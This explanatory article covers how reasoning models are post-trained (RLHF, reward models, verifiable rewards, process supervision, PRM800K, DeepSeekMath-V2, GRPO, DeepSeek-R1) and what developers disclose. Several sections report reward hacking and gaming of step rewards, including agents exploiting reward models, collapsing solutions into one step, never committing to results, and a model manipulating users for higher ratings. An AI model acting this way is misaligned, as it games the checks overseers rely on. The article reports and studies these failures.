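# Human preference feedback in the post-training of reasoning models, and what developers disclose about it

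## How reasoning models are trained after pre-training

A reasoning model is a language model that works through a problem at length before giving its answer. The text it writes while doing so is called its chain of thought. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 made reasoning models famous, and dozens of developers followed in 2025. Training has two phases. In pre-training, a network learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Post-training is all the training after that, which turns the text predictor into a model that follows instructions, reasons and behaves as its developer wants.

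Post-training uses two kinds of signal. One comes from multi-step problems whose answers or proofs a person or a program can check. The other comes from judgments about which of several responses is best, and developers usually call records of these judgments human preference data. Outsiders often know little about either signal. A few developers release all their training data, while some describe both signals in only a sentence or two.

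### From text predictor to reasoning model

A network that has only been pre-trained continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows this with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model names George W. Bush and then continues with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order and an international convention on plant varieties. Tülu 3 405B, which the Allen Institute for AI made by post-training the same network, names Bush, adds his dates in office and stops.

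The usual first step after pre-training is supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to imitate the responses. As in pre-training, each update raises the probability of the tokens (words or parts of words) that appear in the example. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, write all the common methods as one formula. Each update is a sum over tokens, and every token has a weight that sets how far the update moves its probability. In pre-training and supervised fine-tuning the weight is always 1, so a useful step and padding count the same. In reinforcement learning the model writes the responses itself, and the weight depends on a score. Responses that score above average become more likely, and those below average less likely.

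Reinforcement learning only works if the model's attempts receive different scores. Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes a run in which the reward stayed at 0.000 for 156 steps because the model could not yet produce an attempt good enough to earn any. Some supervised fine-tuning beforehand usually prevents this, which is the main reason it comes first.

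After supervised fine-tuning, developers train models on preferences and use reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, but the balance among these stages has shifted considerably. Tülu 3, from late 2024, used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million preference pairs, and only about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. Developers of reasoning models put far more into reinforcement learning. According to Lambert, the core step for these models is either a very large reinforcement learning run or supervised fine-tuning on the outputs of another model that has already had one (distillation). In 2026, several developers began to train separate specialist models and then merge their skills into a single model. Kimi K3 draws on nine specialists and DeepSeek V4 on more than ten. The three-stage sequence is therefore a simplification, but it remains useful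 because nearly every recipe still combines the same methods.

### How comparisons become a reward

The modern use of preferences goes back to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used simulated robots and Atari games. The researchers wanted to train behaviour that people can recognise but cannot easily demonstrate or define. They showed contractors two video clips, each a second or two long, and asked which was better. People compared clips more consistently than they scored them out of ten. Having a person judge every attempt would have been far too expensive, so the researchers trained a second network, the reward model, to predict the comparisons, and trained the agent using its predictions. People gave feedback on less than 1% of what the agent did. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons,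 which took the researchers less than an hour to provide.

To turn choices into scores, they used the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Each response gets a score r, and the difference between two scores fixes the probability that a person prefers one response to the other:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Suppose that the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 1.0. The difference is 1.0, and sigmoid(1.0) is about 0.73, so the reward model predicts that people will choose A roughly 73 times in 100. Training then compares the prediction with what the person did, through the loss

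loss = −log sigmoid(r_chosen − r_rejected)

If the person chose A, the loss is −log(0.73), or about 0.31. If the person chose B, the loss is about 1.31, and the update moves the two scores closer together. Enough such choices would reverse their order. Two equal scores would give a probability of one half and a loss of about 0.69. Training lowers the average loss over all the comparisons.

The formula uses only the difference between scores. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same prediction, so a score of 2.0 on its own does not mean that a response is good. A response can also win a comparison without being correct. As Lambert notes, the chosen response is often just the better of those on offer, and all of them may be wrong.

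OpenAI brought the method to a general-purpose language model with InstructGPT, the direct forerunner of ChatGPT. It hired about 40 contractors, who wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts for supervised fine-tuning (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). For another set of 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked four to nine responses per prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs. OpenAI trained a reward model on these rankings, then used it for reinforcement learning on 31,000 further prompts, with no new human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

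The data behind that result were noisy. Two contractors agreed on a comparison about 73% of the time. Reward models in the same project matched a contractor's choice about as often, with about 72% accuracy, or about 70% for contractors whose choices they had not seen in training.

This recipe is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Its objective has two parts:

maximise: expected reward − β × (drift from a reference model)

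The reference model is usually a frozen copy of the model as it stood after supervised fine-tuning. For a response y to a prompt x, the quantity to maximise is

r(x, y) − β log [π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)]

where π is the probability that the model in training gives to the response, and π_ref the probability that the reference model gives to it. Averaged over the model's own responses, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Say that β is 0.1 and a response scores 3.0, but the model in training is now about 22,000 times as likely to write it as the reference model is. The natural logarithm of 22,000 is about 10, so the penalty is 1.0 and the response counts for 2.0.

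The penalty exists because the reward model only approximates human preferences. It has learned from a limited set of comparisons, and its scores are unreliable on text unlike anything in them. Reinforcement learning searches for high-scoring responses and eventually finds some that the reward model overrates. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring highly on the reward without doing what its designers meant it to measure. The penalty counts heavily against such responses when the reference model would hardly ever have written them. Wang and colleagues point out that it grows without limit as the reference model's probability for a response approaches zero.

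Reward hacking appeared in the first experiments. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout, their Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win any, which led to extremely long volleys. A 2022 Anthropic study, summarised by Wang and colleagues, demonstrated the problem more cleanly. The researchers split their preference data in half, fitted one reward model to each half, trained a language model against the first and measured it with the second. The two scores agreed early on, but at high rewards the first reward model scored the language model higher than the second did. Larger reward models were less affected. If anything, the test understates the problem, because if annotators in both halves favoured long answers, for example, both reward models would learn the same fault and the gap between their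 scores would not reveal it.

### Rewards that a program can check

For some tasks, a developer can use a verifiable reward instead of a reward model. A program computes this score, such as 1 if the final answer matches a known one and 0 if it does not, or 1 if code passes its tests. The model makes several attempts at each problem, the program scores them, and an update makes the successful attempts more likely. This process repeats over the same problems, sometimes hundreds of times. GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1, compares each attempt's score with the average for attempts at the same problem. The model learns nothing from problems it always or never solves, because all the attempts score alike. Lambert reports that many developers therefore keep only problems that the starting model solves between 20% and 80% of the time.

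Two requests show where each signal works: "What is 17 × 24?" and "Write a letter of condolence to a colleague whose father has died."

A program can grade a math problem whose answer is 408 by giving a reward of 1 for 408 and 0 for anything else. Human preferences are a poor guide here, because an annotator in a hurry may choose a confident, neatly laid out 418 over a bare 408, and a reward model fitted to many such choices will reward layout. Preferences are more useful for a condolence letter to a colleague whose father has died, which has no single correct answer. A program could check that the letter mentions the father and stays under 200 words, but a model trained on that check could meet both conditions with a letter that comforts nobody. Most people, shown two such letters, can say which they would rather receive, even if they could not write down the rule they used. Comparisons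 capture that judgment imperfectly, since the annotator is not the bereaved colleague, and the reward model may pick up on length or stock phrases instead of tact.

Verifiable rewards do not eliminate reward hacking, even where they apply. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) describes the program check as removing a component that a model could game. Many developers of reasoning models have also dropped the drift penalty, partly because, in Lambert's account, these rewards are less prone to hacking and partly to let the model explore further from its starting point. Verma is more cautious because a program, though unaffected by flattery, may check the wrong thing. In one of Verma's runs, the training score held steady at 0.50 while the share of exactly correct answers fell from 26.8% to 19.9%. This shows that a model can get worse without its training score falling, but a single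 run on modest hardware is little evidence of how often this happens.

Even when the check is right, it can also reward faulty reasoning. Suppose a model works out 17 × 24 by calculating 17 × 20 as 350 and 17 × 4 as 58, then adding them to get 408. Both products are wrong (they should be 340 and 68), but the errors cancel. Outcome supervision, which grades only the final answer, gives this attempt full marks and makes both mistakes more likely next time. Process supervision grades each step, so it would mark the two multiplications wrong and the addition right. A standard verifiable reward is a form of outcome supervision. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* says the signal indicates success or failure "rather than where it went wrong".

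Process supervision costs more than outcome supervision because it requires a grade for every step. Graders usually label each step correct, neutral or incorrect, and a process reward model learns to predict the labels. The label applies to the step itself, which can be valid without helping to solve the problem. Developers can avoid human graders by having a model continue from a step many times and counting how often it reaches the right answer, though this measures how promising the step is more than whether it is sound. The choice between outcome and process supervision is therefore separate from the choice between human and automated grading.

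### Where a "preference" comes from

The Bradley-Terry loss takes a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. The formula is the same regardless of who made the choice, and in practice the sources of these choices vary widely.

Paid annotators are the classic source of human preference data. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a company that supplies them at about $500,000, with deliveries spread over about six weeks. Quality depends on how annotators are selected and instructed. OpenAI chose its InstructGPT contractors with a screening test, while Anthropic in 2022 selected crowdworkers for the quality of their writing and accepted that they agreed with its researchers only about 63% of the time. In mathematics, code or medicine, an ordinary annotator may be unable to tell which of two answers is right, so developers turn to domain experts. Experts are scarcer, and buyers have to book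 work in mathematics or coding weeks ahead.

Users are another, much cheaper source of preference feedback. ChatGPT has at times shown people two responses side by side and asked them to pick one, and many chat products have thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. Some companies train on these clicks, while others only use them to compare versions of their products, and users can't tell which from the buttons.

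A developer can also write down what makes a good response, either as general principles or as a rubric, which is a list of criteria for a particular prompt. A person or a model then grades responses against this text. When a model does the grading, people contribute the wording of the criteria but not the individual verdicts. Finally, a model can compare two responses with very little guidance, using a prompt that contains the question, the responses and a request for a verdict. Research papers already describe such model verdicts in the terms used for human labelling. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers train smaller judges on "preference annotations" from a language model that serves as the gold standard.

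Some preference pairs don't require a judge. A developer can take a correct and an incorrect solution to the same problem and record the correct one as "chosen". Lambert describes another method, in which a developer asks a model for a poem in which each sentence starts with the letter g, asks again without that condition, and records the first poem as preferred. Verma also lists safety filter verdicts and the outcomes of deployed products as sources of pairs. All of these pairs have the same file format and work with the same training methods, including direct preference optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model.

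Readers cannot tell from the term "human preference data" in a developer's document whether forty contractors, a panel of doctors, millions of users or another language model made the choices. Some developers use the term for comparisons that a model made in people's place. The source matters because each has its own faults. Annotators and users tend to reward length and agreement with their own views, while a model judge passes on biases from its own training. The instructions given to annotators also matter. Ouyang and colleagues told contractors to put helpfulness to the user first when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. They were also unusually frank about whose preferences the model had learned, "mostly our labelers and researchers". Lambert writes that the exact balance between human and AI preference data is unknown for the latest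 models.

### Four degrees of disclosure

How much an outsider can find out depends on what the developer releases, and it helps to keep four degrees apart.

The lowest level of disclosure is a general description. For instance, a developer may state in a model card (the document it publishes on a model's data, tests and risks) that post-training used reinforcement learning, multi-step reasoning data and human preference data. An outsider can test how the finished model behaves and compare the description with the developer's other statements, but can check almost nothing about the training itself.

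Developers of open-weight models release the parameters for download. Researchers can then run the model on any prompts, as often as they like, without the developer changing it in the meantime. They can also examine its internal workings, train it further, and measure whether it favours, for example, agreeable answers over true ones. But they cannot tell from the parameters which preference comparisons produced that tendency, or who made them.

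A published training recipe describes the stages, the rewards, the algorithm and ideally the amounts of data. Other groups can then look for gaps in it and try the method on their own data. Success is good evidence that the method works, but failure is harder to interpret because the cause may be the recipe, an omitted detail or the substitute data.

Outsiders can directly check what went into training only if the developer releases the data and code. They can then count the preference pairs, see how many came from a model, and search the training problems for questions that also appear in the tests. They can also repeat a training stage without one dataset to see what changes, but few groups have the computing power to do this for a large model.

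A developer can publish a technical report without releasing the model's weights or data, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi 1.5 in January 2025. Lambert lists 26 notable technical reports on reasoning models from 2025. Of these models, 24 have open weights and 10 have open data, though two of the 10 released only most of their data. The list overstates how open developers are overall, because it includes only those that published a technical report.

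Human preference data are the scarcest item. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has come with both fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect them. The largest recent releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Secrecy about methods is part of the reason, but the standard contracts of companies that sell such data also often forbid buyers to publish them.

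## Human grading of reasoning steps and proofs: PRM800K and DeepSeekMath-V2

Most human feedback stays private, but in 2023 OpenAI released PRM800K, a set of 800,000 labels that people gave to individual steps of model-written solutions to math problems. The labellers judged whether each step was sound rather than choosing between responses, so the labels are not preferences in the strict sense. A program that matches final answers cannot judge individual steps, but developers of reasoning models still came to rely mainly on such programs. Human grading of reasoning became important again in late 2025 for proofs, which have no final answer to match.

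### DeepMind's comparison on school mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made the first thorough comparison of process and outcome supervision in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter language model on GSM8K, a dataset of grade-school word problems, and measured two kinds of error. Final-answer error is the share of problems the model answered wrong. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems whose solution contains at least one step that people judged wrong.

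In the most outcome-based method, the model wrote 96 solutions to each problem, a program kept those with the right answer, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on them, repeating this cycle several times. The most process-based method was supervised fine-tuning on full human-written solutions. Final-answer errors were nearly equal, at 23.5% for the first method and 22.3% for the second, but trace errors were 19.8% for the first and 11.4% for the second. One solution from the outcome-based method, to a problem about how many face masks a man uses, includes the statement that "there are 2 days in a day" and still reaches the correct answer of 12.

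The trace error rates are rough estimates, because two raters often disagreed about whether a solution with a right answer contained a mistake. The outcome-based method has the higher rate whether a mistake counts only when both raters saw one (7.9% against 4.8%) or when at least one did (31.7% against 18.0%).

DeepMind also collected step labels. Annotators saw a problem, a reference solution and the model's solution, and marked the first step with a major mistake. Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed the qualifying test. After cleaning, the dataset held 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The researchers trained a process reward model on these labels, and also trained an outcome reward model to predict whether a solution's final answer is right. Each reward model helped pick the best of 96 solutions from the model fine-tuned on human solutions. The process reward model cut trace error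 from 11.4% to 3.5%, and the outcome reward model cut it to 4.4%.

The outcome reward model did almost as well without any human step labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on just 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a bad step is easier for a model than working out the answer. They also warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where a wrong step seldom leads to a right answer. In other fields, bad behaviour can be rewarded. A model that manipulates its users, for example, may get higher satisfaction ratings.

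### How OpenAI built and tested PRM800K

OpenAI repeated the comparison in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2024), with harder problems, a stronger model and about 80 times as many step labels. The problems came from MATH, a dataset of competition questions. A version of GPT-4 without any RLHF wrote the solutions, one step per line, and people labelled the steps. OpenAI screened the labellers with 30 questions and later checked their work by mixing in solutions with known labels.

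Labellers marked a step positive if it was correct and reasonable, and negative if it was incorrect or unreasonable. They marked ambiguous steps, such as poor but technically valid suggestions, as neutral. The researchers could decide later whether to count neutral steps as good or bad.

OpenAI chose solutions to show labellers by looking for those with a wrong final answer but a high score from the current process reward model. The reward model must have overrated at least one step in each of these, whereas solutions with obvious errors are of little use for training it. OpenAI retrained the reward model several times as labels came in and used the new version to choose the next batch. In a simulation with smaller models, this kind of selection made labelling about 2.6 times as efficient as random selection did. The finished training set covers 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

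One record in PRM800K concerns the greatest common factor of 20! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 20) and 200,000. The table condenses the model's solution to four steps.

| Step | Outcome supervision | Process supervision |
|---|---|---|
| Factor both numbers and look for common primes | no grade | neutral |
| 200,000 = 2⁵ × 10⁴ = 2⁹ × 5⁴ | no grade | negative |
| 20! contains the factor 2 eighteen times and the factor 5 four times | no grade | labeller has stopped |
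| The common factor is 2⁹ × 5⁴ = 320,000 | wrong answer | labeller has stopped |

The only real mistake is in the second line. 2⁵ × 10⁴ is 320,000, not 200,000. The correct factorisation of 200,000 is 2⁶ × 5⁵, which leads to an answer of 40,000. Outcome supervision marks the whole solution wrong, including the correct analysis of 20!, while process supervision shows where the error is. The labeller stopped at the mistake, as OpenAI's instructions required at this stage of the project, after spending about four and a half minutes on the solution.

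To compare whole solutions, the researchers scored each one by the probability that every step is correct, which they computed by multiplying the reward model's probabilities for the individual steps. A single bad step therefore gives a solution a very low score. If the model assigns 0.98 to each of 14 steps and 0.02 to the wrong one, the product is about 0.015, whereas 15 steps at 0.98 would give 0.74. (The solution above scored 0.011.) Multiplication also lowers the scores of long solutions, since 50 steps at 0.98 give only 0.36.

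For the main test, the model wrote up to 1,860 solutions to each of 500 problems that the researchers had kept out of training. Each method then selected one solution per problem, and a program checked that solution's answer.

| Method of selection | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| Process reward model | 78.2% |
| Outcome reward model | 72.4% |
| Majority vote (the most common answer) | 69.6% |

On 234 questions from recent exams in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the ranking was the same, with scores of 72.9%, 63.8% and 61.3%. But the two reward models were trained on different solutions, so the main test doesn't isolate the effect of step labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which the large process reward model replaced the human labellers and all the small reward models were trained on identical solutions. Process supervision again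 produced better results.

This is strong evidence that step labels produce a better selector, but much weaker evidence about their value in reinforcement learning, which the researchers deliberately left out. The model that wrote the solutions had never trained against the reward model, so it could not have learned to exploit it.

OpenAI published the labels, the labellers' instructions, its answer-checking code and the scored solutions from the main test, but not the GPT-4-based models. It released no comparable labels with o1, its first reasoning model.

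### Why step grading did not become the standard recipe

DeepSeek tried process reward models early in its work on R1 and gave them up. *DeepSeek-R1* has a section on unsuccessful attempts, which *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning. In PRM800K each step was a line of a tidy solution, but a long chain of thought contains guesses, dead ends and fresh starts. It was also hard to judge whether an intermediate step was correct. A guess that the model tests and then drops may be wrong and still useful. DeepSeek also wrote that using a model to reward steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and that the reward model would need retraining.

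DeepSeek also abandoned Monte Carlo tree search, a method that explores many possible continuations of a partial answer. The method needs a second model to estimate which continuations are promising, and DeepSeek found it hard to train one that was good enough. It eventually trained R1's reasoning with rewards computed by fixed rules. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) concludes that the model's abilities are due to hard questions, a reliable verifier and enough computing power more than to large-scale human annotation.

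Expert step labels are also expensive, slow and hard to scale, according to *MM-PRM* (2025). Math-Shepherd avoided human graders by estimating the labels from sampled continuations, but this method needs a known answer. A 2024 evaluation, reported in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), found that existing process reward models usually failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH. Ordinary language models told to criticise each step did better.

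Later experiments confirm that models exploit step rewards, though "inevitably" may be too strong. In *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter model trained against a process reward model eventually wrote a single reasoning step and stopped. In another run, it put its entire solution into one long step. Both behaviours defeat the purpose of grading step by step. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) describes a similar problem in agents that edit videos. After the 30th update, their reward for good intermediate behaviour kept rising while their success at the task fell. They kept gathering evidence and often never committed to a result. The researchers reduced the problem by phasing out the step reward between updates 20 and 30, so that it guided only early training.

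Rewarding only final answers also has a drawback. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines models that reach correct answers to science questions through shortcuts, such as guessing an answer and then checking that it fits. The paper attributes these shortcuts to reinforcement learning on final answers, which rewards a lucky search as much as a derivation. The researchers have not tested this conjecture with a training experiment, but it fits DeepMind's much earlier finding about right answers with wrong steps.

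### How DeepSeek trained a grader for proofs

Final-answer rewards do not work for proofs, because the statement to be proved is known in advance and only the argument can be right or wrong. DeepSeek returned to human grading for proofs in November 2025, ten months after R1. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo et al., 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often wrote invalid proofs and often accepted invalid proofs as correct.

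DeepSeek collected 17,503 problems from the website Art of Problem Solving, mostly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof received 1, a generally sound proof with small errors or gaps received 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed proof received 0. The experts scored whole proofs, so they did not have to decide where one step ends and the next begins. DeepSeek does not say how many proofs the experts scored.

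The company then trained a verifier, a language model that reads a proof, lists its faults and gives a score. Its reward was

verifier reward = format × (1 − |verifier's score − expert's score|)

where format is 1 if the output has the required form and 0 otherwise. If the experts gave a proof 0.5 and the verifier gives it 1, the reward is 0.5. If the experts gave it 0, the reward is 0.

Under this reward, a verifier can earn full marks for giving a flawed proof the right score even if it invents the flaw. So DeepSeek asked experts to grade the verifier's written criticisms too, on the same three-point scale, and trained a "meta-verifier" on those grades. The meta-verifier checks whether the faults exist and whether they justify the score. DeepSeek multiplied the verifier's reward by this new grade, so the verifier lost the reward if it invented a fault. The average quality of the criticisms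 rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the verifier's scores stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier was used to measure that quality as well as to set the reward, so part of the gain could come from criticisms that get higher grades from the meta-verifier without being better.

The verifier in turn supplied the reward for a proof generator. The generator had to write a proof and then assess it in the same format as the verifier:

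generator reward = format × (0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × self-assessment)

The self-assessment term is high when the generator's score for its own proof matches the verifier's and the meta-verifier accepts its reasons. A generator that writes a worthless proof earns 0 if it claims the proof is perfect, but can earn 0.24 if it admits that the proof fails and explains why. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1. The generator therefore earns the most by finding and fixing its mistakes before it answers, but it also gains by admitting those it cannot fix. Its instructions also warn that if it cheats, "we will know, and you will be penalized!"

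As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and took experts longer to find. DeepSeek first gave the experts several of the verifier's analyses to review, since confirming a suspected fault is easier than finding one. It then automated the review:

1. The verifier analyses each new proof many times.
2. The meta-verifier checks every analysis that reports a fault, also several times, and a majority decides whether the fault is real.
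3. If enough valid analyses agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If no reported fault survives, it gets 1.
4. DeepSeek discards the unclear cases or sends them to experts.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labels entirely with labels from models. DeepSeek says its quality checks showed good agreement with experts but gives no agreement rate. People still determined what counted as a good proof, through the scoring rules and the early expert scores.

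In the most demanding tests, the system started with 64 proofs for each problem and 64 analyses of each proof, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds. Human experts graded the results. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on a fifth. Both scores were at gold-medal level. On the 2024 Putnam, a contest for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120; the top human score was 90.

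The human grading makes these results more convincing than DeepSeek's comparison of DeepSeekMath-V2 with GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 91 easier problems. In that comparison, DeepSeek's own verifier did the grading, and only DeepSeekMath-V2 had been trained to get high scores from it.

DeepSeek released the model's weights and described the training method, including the reward formulas and the full scoring instructions. Shao and colleagues do not announce a release of the expert scores. Another group could adopt the method but would have to hire its own mathematicians to provide the initial scores.

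### Proof graders with fewer human labels

Several projects in 2026 built on this approach or looked for cheaper labels. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) trains a 35-billion-parameter verifier using a meta-verifier that compares the verifier's criticisms with expert judgments. The system reads each proof eight times and accepts it only if it passes every time. If one reading caught a subtle flaw 40% of the time, eight independent readings would catch it about 98% of the time. But readings by the same model are not fully independent, and more readings also produce more false alarms. Still, the system clearly outscored GPT-5.5, at its "xhigh" setting, on proofs that neither had trained on for the task. *ProofVerifier* (2026) used several models to label proofs and had people audit the labels, which cut the annotation work more than twelvefold.

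*LeanPRM* (Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) returned to grading steps, but replaced human labellers with Lean, a program that checks proofs written in a formal language. A Claude model wrote each proof in ordinary mathematical prose and paired every step with a Lean version, without seeing whether Lean accepted it. Steps before the first failure counted as correct, and the failed step and all later ones as incorrect. A second model call was meant to filter out failures that came only from the formal language. This produced 152,005 step labels on 10,634 proofs.

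The researchers then trained two copies of a 4-billion-parameter model in the same way, one on these labels and one on PRM800K. The LeanPRM version did better on four of five tests, including one that uses olympiad-level proofs, where it scored 66.4 against 57.0. The PRM800K version did better on the fifth, ProcessBench, scoring 83.0 against 74.9. Since PRM800K consists of solutions to problems with short answers, its weaker results on proofs may be due more to the kind of mathematics than to the quality of human labels.

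The automatic labels are also noisy. In a blind audit, Claude Opus 5 found no error in 20 of the 47 proofs labelled incorrect. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues removed the error types that mostly reflected trouble with Lean, but in the two largest remaining types, the auditor still judged 26 of 60 steps labelled wrong to be sound. Commercial models without special training were far ahead on the olympiad-level test, scoring from 80.7 to 85.4. The researchers released their labelled proofs, so others can check the disputed steps.

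## DeepSeek-R1: a reasoning model with a published recipe

After abandoning step grading, DeepSeek trained R1's reasoning on problems with checkable answers and used preferences only near the end. DeepSeek (2025) released the model on 20 January 2025 and described its performance as "on par with OpenAI-o1". It made the weights publicly available for download and explained the training in a preprint. *Nature* published a revised version that September, with a long supplement that describes both training signals in unusual detail and includes the prompt used to produce the preference data.

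### How GRPO compares answers

R1's reinforcement learning uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, 16 in R1's case. Each answer earns a reward r, and GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If 4 of the 16 answers are right and earn 1, while the other 12 earn 0, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each right answer then has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or +1.73, and each wrong answer has an advantage of (0 − 0.25) / 0.433, or −0.58. The update makes the right answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely, in proportion to these advantages.

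| Right answers out of 16 | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 0 or 16 | no signal | no signal |

A rare success therefore counts for a lot, and so does a rare failure.

GRPO then adjusts the model to maximise the following quantity, averaged over the group:

min(ρ_i × A_i, clip(ρ_i, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A_i) − β × drift_i

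Here ρ_i is the probability that the current model gives to answer i, divided by the probability the model gave it when it wrote the answer. The two can differ because DeepSeek had the model write 8,192 answers at a time, then used them for 16 updates of 512 answers each. The clip function limits how much a single batch can change the model. If ε were 0.2, a right answer would stop affecting the updates once its probability had risen by 20%. DeepSeek set ε to 10 in R1's first round of reinforcement learning, so the probability could rise to 11 times its original value before the limit applied. DeepSeek warns that a lower limit can stop many tokens from contributing to the updates and that a higher one may make training unstable.

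The last term is the penalty for drifting from a reference model. GRPO estimates the drift for each answer as

drift_i = π_ref / π − log(π_ref / π) − 1

where π and π_ref are again the two models' probabilities for the answer. If the current model is twice as likely to write it, the drift is 0.5 + 0.69 − 1, or 0.19. DeepSeek set β to 0.001, which makes the penalty tiny beside an advantage of 1.73. It also replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so over thousands of steps the model could move a long way from where it started.

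The older standard algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), also trains a value model, a second network about the same size as the main model, to predict the eventual reward from a partial answer. DeepSeek argues that this prediction is especially hard for long chains of thought, because the main model may later reject what it has written. GRPO needs no value model because it uses the group's average reward as the expected reward. This saves memory and computing power but does not necessarily give better results. When DeepSeek compared the two algorithms on MATH with a 16-billion-parameter model, PPO did considerably worse than GRPO at its usual setting, but nearly as well after careful tuning.

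### R1-Zero: training on answers and format alone

Before R1, DeepSeek trained an experimental model called R1-Zero. DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base, a pre-trained network with 671 billion parameters, without any supervised fine-tuning. It hypothesized that human-written solutions might keep the model from discovering better ways to reason.

DeepSeek used a short template to instruct the model to write its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. The reward gave equal weight to accuracy and format. To score accuracy, a program compared the answer with the known one or ran the model's code against tests. To score format, a program checked that the reasoning was inside its tags. DeepSeek used no reward model here because it had seen reward hacking occur with such models in large-scale reinforcement learning.

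DeepSeek tracked R1-Zero's progress on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. The model's average score rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps, and it reached 86.7% with a majority vote over several answers. The answers grew longer throughout, and both length and score jumped at step 8,200, when DeepSeek raised the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens. Words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent as at the start.

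DeepSeek presents these words as signs of self-reflection. Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, is sceptical. He points out in Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* that training rewards every token in a right answer, including those in tangents and dead ends. If you train only on outcomes, he says, you should not "delude yourself that it learned something about the process". His objection means that a chain of thought full of "wait" and "check" is weak evidence of how the model reached its answer, though the objection does not cast doubt on the scores.

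Kambhampati also warns that a fixed set of test problems cannot distinguish reasoning from memory, since the model may have seen the answers in its pre-training data. DeepSeek removed training texts that shared ten-word sequences with test questions and took its math problems for post-training from contests held before 2023, but it admits that paraphrased test questions could remain. The 2025 AIME is better evidence because it took place after R1's release. The finished R1 solved 75% of those problems, compared with 79.8% of the 2024 problems, so memorisation probably explains little of its score.

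The method also depends on a capable starting model. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, a group of 16 attempts will contain a right answer only about 15% of the time, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. DeepSeek first tried reinforcement learning on models with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters, but they failed to improve meaningfully on the AIME and tended to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Models with 32 billion parameters or more made substantial gains.

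### The four stages of R1

R1-Zero's reasoning was often hard to read and mixed English with Chinese. The model was also poor at following instructions and at general writing. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages, starting again from V3-Base:

1. **Cold start.** DeepSeek had R1-Zero solve thousands of problems and kept the readable solutions with right answers. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a natural, conversational style. A language model then rewrote more examples in the same way, and people checked its work. DeepSeek fine-tuned V3-Base on the results.
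2. **First reinforcement learning.** The model trained on problems with checkable answers, with an extra reward for keeping its chain of thought in one language.
3. **Second fine-tuning.** The model from stage 2 wrote several solutions to each of a large set of problems, and DeepSeek kept the correct ones. It added examples of writing, translation and other general tasks, then fine-tuned V3-Base again on the combined set of about 800,000 samples.
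4. **Second reinforcement learning.** The model trained for 1,700 more steps on checkable problems and, towards the end, on general requests scored by reward models.

Because stage 3 began again from V3-Base, what the model had learned in stage 2 carried over only through the solutions it wrote.

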